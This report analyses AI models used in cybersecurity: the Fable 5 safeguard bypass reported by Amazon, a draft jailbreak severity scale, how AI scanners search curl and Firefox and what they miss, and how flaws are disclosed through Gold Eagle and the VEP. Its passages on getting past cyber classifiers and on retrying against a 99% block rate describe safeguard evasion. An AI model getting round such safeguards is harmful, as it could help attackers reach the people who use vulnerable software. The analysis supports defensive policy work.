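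To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques.

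The fix probably prevented little harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it, so a user may still get much the same help.

The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. Security researchers had already complained about false alarms at launch. One told TechCrunch that even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

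Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, praised both the old and the new safeguards. If that report is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the department to act.

### Scoring the bypass

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had not agreed on how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Project Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

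Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Uncertain: the request was simple, but the model demonstrated only one exploit |
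| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Probably high, though Amazon reported it privately |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

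Amazon's finding is therefore CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. If officials were right that the bypass gave attackers something new, its simplicity and ease of discovery would also count, and the level could be much higher. Assessors can also raise the final level, for example if a jailbreak reveals a critical new vulnerability, but they can't lower it.

The scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have focused it on whether other models could do the same, which CAISI could have tested directly. A fair test would have to cover both the examples in Amazon's report and what else the technique could unlock. The choice of scorer would also matter, since a developer has a reason to give its own model's jailbreak a zero.

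### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. An administration official had told Axios after the Fable 5 order that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and the request was consistent with that. This time the government acted before the public launch, so no customer lost a model already in use.

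UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept working to block them. These were a more serious kind of flaw than the narrow bypass Amazon reported, yet GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July without export controls. The government's response evidently depended on when a flaw came to light and whether the company went along with the government's request, as well as on how severe the jailbreak was.

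### Who bore the cost

No public evidence links Amazon's technique to a real attack. The known harm came from the government's response and Anthropic's decision to cut off all users.

Fable 5's users lost the model for more than two weeks. Businesses that had built it into their products had to find every system that sent requests to it and switch them to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee might be using a restricted model through an internal tool. Approved US organisations lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other Glasswing partners were still waiting for it on 30 June. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so some defenders may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

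Security researchers feared longer-lasting harm. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic later relaxed this restriction in Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 but permits some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

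Anthropic lost sales and had to defend its judgement in public. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also stood to lose from reporting the problem. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and such reactions may discourage other companies from reporting flaws to the government.

Apparently, no tester has had to explain publicly why it missed the bypass. The four House members asked who had evaluated the model for the Commerce Department's order, but not what US testers had done before the launch or why they had not found Amazon's technique.

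Holding a tester responsible would be hard without knowing what the safeguards were supposed to block. In its list, published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic treats fixing simple vulnerabilities as a benign use that the classifiers should allow, and finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot find as a use they should block. Amazon's request was close to that boundary. A government tester who saw Fable 5 repair flawed code before the launch could reasonably have concluded that it was working as intended.

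## How early-access models search critical software, and what they miss

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws in a program. Many defenders want such models to do this so that someone can fix the flaws. Anthropic gives selected organisations less restricted models for this work and also runs its own searches. By November 2026, its models had found almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Outside experts had checked about one in six of them.

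### How a scan works

The model starts with the program's source code and, usually, a computer on which it can build and run the program. Software called a scaffold carries out the commands that the model writes, as in a hacking test. The scaffold that Anthropic shares with some customers maps the code, sends several copies of the model to search different parts, sorts their findings and writes reports. A companion tool identifies the parts of the program that attackers are likely to target, so that the model can search those first. If the tool ranks a part too low, the model is more likely to miss a flaw there.

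Testers can also miss a flaw because of how they build the program. Programmers can build curl with any of several encryption libraries, and one flaw listed in curl's October records exists only in copies built with GnuTLS. A hostile server could make such a copy send out memory beyond the data it was supposed to send, because GnuTLS sometimes reports sending more bytes than curl gave it. A scanner that builds curl with another library can't trigger this flaw, and one that only reads the code would need information about this GnuTLS behavior to find it.

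Next, the model reads the code and looks for possible flaws. When Stenberg published the results of the May scan of curl with Mythos, he explained that AI tools can detect a comment that contradicts the code below it, or code that breaks the rules of the protocol it implements. The scan also used a list of curl's past vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere, which favours familiar kinds of error. Stenberg had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of known kinds.

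A model may miss a flaw that depends on an unusual order of events, such as the serious curl flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported in September. According to Stenberg, to trigger it, the server had to pause an upload, send part of a reply and then end the transfer while keeping the connection open. The application then had to release its record of that transfer before shutting down the part of curl that manages all transfers. Each piece of code might look correct when read on its own.

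The model then tries to trigger the fault, for example with an input that crashes the program. A crash is good evidence of a bug, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could cause it in normal use. If the attempt fails, the model may dismiss a real fault because it chose the wrong input.

The May scan of curl apparently left out this step. Its methodology note describes the model reading files and then checking each suspected flaw by rereading the source. One flaw it missed would have shown up in a test. According to curl's advisory, a debugging version of the program stops with an error when the flaw occurs, although this happens only if an application uses a very rare option.

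One error can cause several crashes, so someone has to merge duplicate reports to avoid inflating the count, but merging too many reports can hide a separate flaw. The total also depends on whether one counts findings, errors or CVE records, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One finding on Anthropic's list combines two errors in the operating system FreeBSD and has two CVE records.

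Finally, a human reproduces the fault and judges how serious it is. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do this for open-source software, and it acknowledges that they may sometimes accept a false finding or reject a real one. The program's maintainers make their own judgement when they receive the report. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are often hundreds of lines long and repetitive, but says they usually include a good way to reproduce the problem. Preparing that used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work.

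### Who can use the models

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with twelve large technology companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It had about 50 partners by late May and later added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The first partners build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic provides the models for defensive work.

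Volunteer projects had more trouble getting access. Anthropic offered it to them through Alpha-Omega, which supports the security of open-source software. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks, but never got to use the model. Someone who already had access ran one scan for him instead. Stenberg didn't mind much, since he had little time to experiment with prompts. But a maintainer who only receives a report can't ask the model to look again at a file that seems suspicious.

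Anthropic has since also launched OSS Scanner, which searches enrolled open-source projects on the company's own machines and sends them the results. One of curl's maintainers applied in late October, and the project was quickly accepted (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model it used or how often it repeated the scans.

Organisations outside early-access programmes such as Glasswing can still search their code with public models, though these are weaker scanners and Fable 5's safeguards block some of this work. Anthropic lets verified security professionals work without certain safeguards. It also sells Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses. Anthropic says customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks.

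OpenAI offers a scanning tool, Codex Security, in addition to its Daybreak programme for defenders. Before the Mythos scan, the curl project used Codex Security and tools from two smaller companies, AISLE and Zeropath. Over eight to ten months, the three tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not say how many came from each tool, so Codex Security's share is unclear.

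The US government also searches its own systems. Besides the NSA's trials on military networks, an official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to a headline SecurityWeek ran beside Arghire's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). But the number of systems searched and the share of findings that proved real are missing, so the statement is weak evidence of how well the model performed.

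### Anthropic's figures

Most available numbers come from the developer. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) covers open-source flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models produced a candidate | 37,966 | |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| The firms judged it valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
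| Maintainers received a report | 5,087, in 680 projects | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
| Maintainers acknowledged it | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion, so the first number is not a count of vulnerabilities. The 94.2% applies only to the findings the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the error rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. The firms had not reviewed most of the reports that maintainers received.

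The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has doubled since the spring. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard text copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Fixes depend heavily on how much time maintainers have, so a low share is poor evidence that the reports were wrong.

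Mythos Preview tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Anthropic reported that by late May the model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

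Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because Anthropic's ledger of individual findings showed 245 withdrawn and only 202 fixed. This comparison is a little unfair, since a fix can take months. The withdrawals were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 findings, which would not be surprising if some had never had an outside review. His stronger criticism is that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202.

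The figures for Glasswing partners are harder to assess because Anthropic did not say how many findings the partners had rejected. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Neither the May update nor the dashboard gives the cost of the scans, so readers can't work out from them how much it costs to find a real flaw.

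Outside benchmarks don't show what share of flaws a model finds. Mythos Preview came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but these measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Anthropic supported the development of both. The security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of attacks on websites. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic has withheld too much detail, but he gives no comparison of his own. Projects that have used several models on the same code provide better evidence.

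### What maintainers report

Early access to Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla also reported almost no false positives.

The model did not produce the result alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* mentions that other AI models helped. Mozilla also built its own scaffold, which let the model run tests and check suspected flaws automatically, and regarded it as central to the result. Some of the 271 flaws were weaknesses in one layer of the browser's defences and would not let an attacker take over the browser by themselves.

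Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that this technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Firefox is well placed to do this because, unlike many other programs and devices, it normally updates itself.

Anthropic's list also includes serious flaws in other widely used software. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that forged security certificates, which an attacker could have used to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Two flaws in Linux let someone who already had access to a machine gain greater control over it. But the list contains only flaws with published records, so it doesn't show how many mistaken reports the developers of Linux or wolfSSL had to read.

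Curl's maintainers have also published the claims they rejected. Of the four from the May report, three were false alarms about limits that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg reported that the maintainers accepted five, all as low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The one remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

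The scanner's accuracy in these results depends on what counts as correct. It described a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a real vulnerability in only five (11%). The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, and the definitions explain much of the similarity. The dashboard counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach.

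The rate is 11% partly because curl's maintainers had recently raised their standards and now reject more claims that depend on option combinations nobody is likely to use. Software that has had less scrutiny might also produce a better rate. Still, a maintainer deciding whether to drop other work for a report needs to know whether users are in danger, and 11% is the more useful figure for that.

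Real bugs take up maintainers' time even when they aren't dangerous. Eleven of those reported on 5 November still had no fix two weeks later, and Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. The project had already stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its maintainers could rest, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while.

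He doesn't want to ignore AI reports, though. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and AI had played some part in every report of the last few months. The invented flaws that used to fill such reports had almost disappeared since the spring. The difficulty now is the large number of reports, which are mostly accurate.

### Flaws in code that Mythos had already searched

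Curl also has an unusually good record of what a scan missed. Version 8.20.0 came out on 29 April, a week before the Mythos scan. Curl's table for that version lists 18 vulnerabilities, all of which the next release fixed. One should be the vulnerability that the scan found, and the other 17 were almost certainly in the code that Mythos searched.

One of them, which AISLE found, dated from March 2001. Arghire reported that it could make curl reuse an existing connection after an application had changed the certificate or key that identified it. Three others were memory-handling errors, although the scan had reported no vulnerabilities of that type.

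In the autumn, curl disclosed another memory error, present since version 7.44.0. The October release fixed the serious flaw that Anthropic's researcher had reported and at least eight low-severity flaws that were already in the code at the time of the May scan. One of the low-severity flaws was a memory error in the code for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, which the scan's report had listed as covered in "full depth".

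That makes at least 28 known flaws in the code that Mythos searched: one of high severity, four medium and 23 low. The scan reported one of them, or about 4%.

The 4% figure comes from one short scan of curl, a very well-tested program, by someone outside the project. Earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws, so the figure doesn't show what share of flaws Mythos finds in general. AISLE's engineers, who have found more published vulnerabilities in curl than anyone else, needed about a year to find 35. Claude models also found some of the flaws that the May scan had missed, including the one involving GnuTLS.

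These misses probably also did little harm. When Arghire wrote in June, there were no public reports of anyone successfully using a curl flaw in an attack.

### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

When a scanner reports no flaws, the program may have none, or the scanner may have missed them all. To tell which is more likely, a software maker needs to know the detection rate, the share of real flaws that the scanner finds. If a program has three flaws and the scanner has an independent, even chance of finding each one, it will miss all three one time in eight.

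Even a much better scanner usually misses at least one flaw in a large program. If it had a 90% chance of finding each of 20 flaws, it would miss at least one about 88% of the time, and a single missed flaw may be enough for an attacker.

Fewer false alarms can mean more misses. A scanner that reports only near-certain findings wastes little of a maintainer's time but leaves out real vulnerabilities that it could not confirm. Stenberg guessed that the May scan had used a high threshold for certainty. That scan claimed five vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers accepted one. The November scan claimed 45, and they had to reject 40 to find the five they accepted. The two scans covered different versions of curl and may have used different models, so the threshold is only one possible reason for the difference.

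A clean result also becomes outdated. Curl's developers change its code about 11 times a day, and any change can introduce a new flaw. The result applies only to the version the model searched, in the configurations it tried.

Developers could measure detection rates by running a scanner on an old version of a program whose flaws are now public. Curl 8.20.0 would make a good test because it is now known to have at least 28 vulnerabilities. But a model trained after their publication might recognise them from curl's advisories, and its score would then overstate its ability to find unknown flaws. The test would also include only flaws that earlier searchers found.

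### Estimating how many flaws remain

Comparing the flaws found by two scanners can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. The method comes from ecologists, who mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one scanner finds 120 flaws in a program, another finds 100, and 80 are common to both. The second scanner found 80 of the first scanner's 120 flaws, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws in the program, its 100 finds imply a total of

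120 × 100 ÷ 80 = 150.

Together the scanners found 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 different flaws, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. Allowing for chance alone, a 95% range for the total is roughly 142 to 158, so between about 2 and 18 flaws remain. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the scanners had shared 70 finds instead of 80, the estimated total would be 171 and about 21 flaws would remain.

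The calculation assumes that the scanners work independently, so that a flaw found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some flaws are easy for every scanner to find and others are hard for all of them. Suppose the program also contains 60 flaws that neither scanner can recognise. The scanners would still report 120 and 100 flaws, with 80 in common, and the estimate would still be 150. The true total would be 210, leaving 70 flaws undiscovered rather than the estimated 10.

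AI scanners probably share blind spots, since their developers train them on much of the same public code and the same published vulnerabilities. They have also found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them, according to Garrity.

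False alarms instead raise the estimate, because two scanners rarely make the same mistake. If 12 of the first scanner's 120 findings and 10 of the second's 100 were false, and none of the false findings matched, the correct calculation would be 108 × 90 ÷ 80, or about 122. A human therefore has to remove the false findings and decide which reports describe the same flaw before calculating the estimate.

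Fixing flaws between scans has a similar effect. Curl's maintainers repair a flaw soon after they confirm it, so the next scanner can't find it again. This makes the overlap between successive scans too small, and the formula would give far too high a total. Both scanners need to search the same version of the program. It also helps if they work differently, for example if one is an AI model and the other is a fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes.

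## Who is told about the software flaws that models find

A flaw that a model finds becomes less dangerous only when someone who can fix it learns about it. Security researchers mostly follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. US law generally doesn't require a finder to tell anyone. A government agency that finds a flaw may have a reason to keep it secret, because it could use the flaw for spying.

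### From a finding to an installed fix

The serious curl flaw that an Anthropic researcher privately reported in September 2026 followed the usual path. Curl's maintainers confirmed the report, wrote a fix and released it in October. Manufacturers whose phones, cars or televisions contain curl then have to include the fix in their own updates, and owners have to install those updates.

When a finder can't reach the maker, or a flaw affects many products, a coordinator can help. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes the process at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. An analyst checks old cases and the public CVE catalogue to see whether the flaw is new, then opens a case and puts the finder in touch with the maker. They communicate through VINCE, an online platform run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The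 maker checks the claim, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary. The flaw also gets a severity score and a CVE number, which serves as a shared identifier.

Finders usually set a deadline so that a maker can't ignore them forever. Many allow 90 days before they publish. CERT/CC normally allows 45.

### Where the flood of reports causes delays

AI models had found few previously unknown software vulnerabilities before 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first discovery to 2024 and gives reported totals in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then found more than 500.

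A modest shortage of maintainers can cause long delays. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports a week and can fix 80. After a year, 1,040 reports are waiting. If the maintainers take them in order, a new report waits 13 weeks, or 91 days, before anyone starts on it. By then a 90-day deadline has passed, and the finder may publish a flaw that has no fix.

Sorting real flaws from invented ones used to take up much of this time. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks that worry is now "probably a bit outdated", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Curl's experience supports this view, but fixing flaws still depends heavily on people. Human engineers wrote and reviewed all 271 Firefox patches that followed Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, according to the security company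 Eclypsium.

Junk reports written with AI also affect people who never use it. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes an experienced researcher who may stop reporting to some reward programmes because they no longer distinguish him from people with no track record. If researchers like him stop, projects could lose some of their best human reports.

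Later steps are also under strain. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI-found flaws are overwhelming the CVE catalogue and lowering the quality of its data. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities on 28 September. CISA now tells federal agencies to fix flaws in order of real-world risk.

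Installing patches matters more than before because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to build an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and validate vulnerabilities, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late.

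Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI and sends selected ones to VINCE, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* quotes a White House official as saying that Gold Eagle would also search for flaws with closed models, including Mythos. Nobody has to join or report anything, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix its software.

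Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, sees some value in the idea, since a clearinghouse would save maintainers work if it checked reports and merged duplicates before sending them on. But she points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that it can prevent duplicate scans only among its own participants. She also doubts that one central list of priorities could suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

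Critics told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead this work. It does have close ties to the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos. Alex Stamos, now at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned the task. CISA has lost staff, including the head of its vulnerability response work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that departure in October in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

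Gold Eagle's source of funding is unclear. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. Moussouris says that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

A store of unfixed flaws also attracts thieves, because anyone who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in many products at once. At the clearinghouse's launch, officials told The Record that they were still building a way to share the flaws without leaks (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

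There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. In August CISA published guidance telling people to keep using VINCE for traditional reports, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Moussouris urged the government to record how quickly software makers fixed flaws before Gold Eagle began, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped.

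### If the clearinghouse does not pass on a flaw

Suppose a bank tells Gold Eagle about a flaw in a payment program, staff give it a low priority, and criminals find the same flaw three months later. No public rule appears to make Gold Eagle responsible for failing to warn the program's maker. The order sets no deadline for passing on a report and gives the maker and its customers no enforceable rights. CERT/CC's 45-day period would apply only if the report reached CERT/CC.

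The bank can reduce this risk by telling the maker directly. Lorenc expects most finders to do that anyway and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination.

Submitting flaws could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect companies that share such information with the government, but only under certain conditions. K&L Gates cautions that a report sent through a university's platform might not qualify. The act had lapsed several times since September 2025, and at Gold Eagle's launch it was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

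### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies sometimes find software flaws that nobody else knows about. They can tell the software's maker about a flaw, which protects users, or keep it secret for intelligence work. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017 as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*.

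An agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA runs the secretariat, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those agencies then have five business days to respond to the submitting agency's recommendation. If they disagree, they have seven more to reach agreement before the matter goes to a review board.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the CIA. It weighs a flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how widely people use the product and how much harm an attack could do. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should tell the product's maker within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps a flaw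 secret, it reviews the flaw at least once a year.

In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The figure does not show how many it withheld. By comparison, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single day. A process built around meetings and written recommendations could struggle to keep up if agencies used such scanners widely.

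### Does it cover flaws found during early access?

If an NSA employee uses an unreleased model to find a software vulnerability that is new and not public, the process appears to cover it. But the 2017 rules allow agreements with private companies to restrict what the government discloses, so the secret nondisclosure terms for early access could limit what the agency may tell the software's maker about the flaw.

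The process applies to agencies, so it does not cover a flaw that a developer or trusted partner finds and reports directly to the software's maker. It is less clear what happens when a company tells the government about a flaw that the maker does not know about. The Treasury consults the NSA, among other agencies, on Gold Eagle, and K&L Gates found no published confidentiality rules for submissions as of late July. A bank that reported an unfixed flaw could therefore be informing an agency that could exploit it.

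The 2017 rules are harder to apply to jailbreaks, because they concern weaknesses in information systems and were not written with ways to make a chatbot misbehave in mind. No public rule makes clear whether the NSA would have to submit a jailbreak it found after the test, while using the model for its own work.

### The NSA as tester and as spy agency

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it also breaks into foreign networks. Critics of this arrangement can point to EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and hackers leaked the tool in April. Many organisations had still not installed the fix in May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

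An early-access model could make this conflict worse. If it finds hundreds of flaws in foreign and American products, an agency can gain a lot by keeping some of them secret. The agency could also prefer a longer test, since every extra day lets it find more flaws before the public gets the model.

The main defense of the NSA's role is that nobody else in the US government can do the job as well. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. People who know how to break systems are often the best at defending them. The agency does disclose some flaws. In January 2020, it told Microsoft about a serious error in how Windows checked digital certificates.

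This is a good reason for the NSA to take part in testing, but a weaker one for it to control the tests, the information about flaws and the secretariat that handles disclosure. Another body could run the disclosure process and still ask the NSA for technical advice. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 and ChatGPT Agent also suggests that the expertise gap is smaller than VandeHei's description implies, at least for ordinary hacking tests.

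### HAWK: an easy case for disclosure

These arrangements are harder to apply to flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. A weakness in a widely used method may affect thousands of products from different makers, and no single patch can remove it. The makers have to replace the method, which can take years.

This problem did not arise with HAWK because nobody had deployed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. One researcher and Mythos Preview had found it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Halving key strength is a severe loss because strength is measured in powers of two. Cutting it from 128 bits to 64 reduces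 an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July.

Anyone could check the result because the researchers could share code that recovered keys from a weaker version of HAWK and forged signatures (Cryptography Engineering, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026). Anthropic also reported a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. That claim is harder to check, but the attack posed no danger to users because it reaches only 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling (PostQuantum).

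The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work. The world is already replacing its older encryption, so it is useful to find bad candidate replacements before anyone relies on them.

### The December 2026 encryption dispute

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption already in use. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

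On 2 December the NSA publicly called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the main danger is some years away.

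The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. A small team coordinating closely with the agency would do any further work (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

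In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and announced no pause.

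Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Other organisations can do the same without knowing which older method is weak. This makes secrecy about the details easier to defend than it would be for an ordinary software flaw, where the maker needs the details to write a fix. But without the details, outsiders can't judge how urgent the move is or which systems to move first. Delay is also risky, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a way to break the encryption.

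Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure without slowing research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), warned against assuming that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. That fear supports tighter security and perhaps doing less of the research. The joint statement gives some support to Goldwasser's view, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could too. A pause by American companies would also not stop researchers elsewhere.

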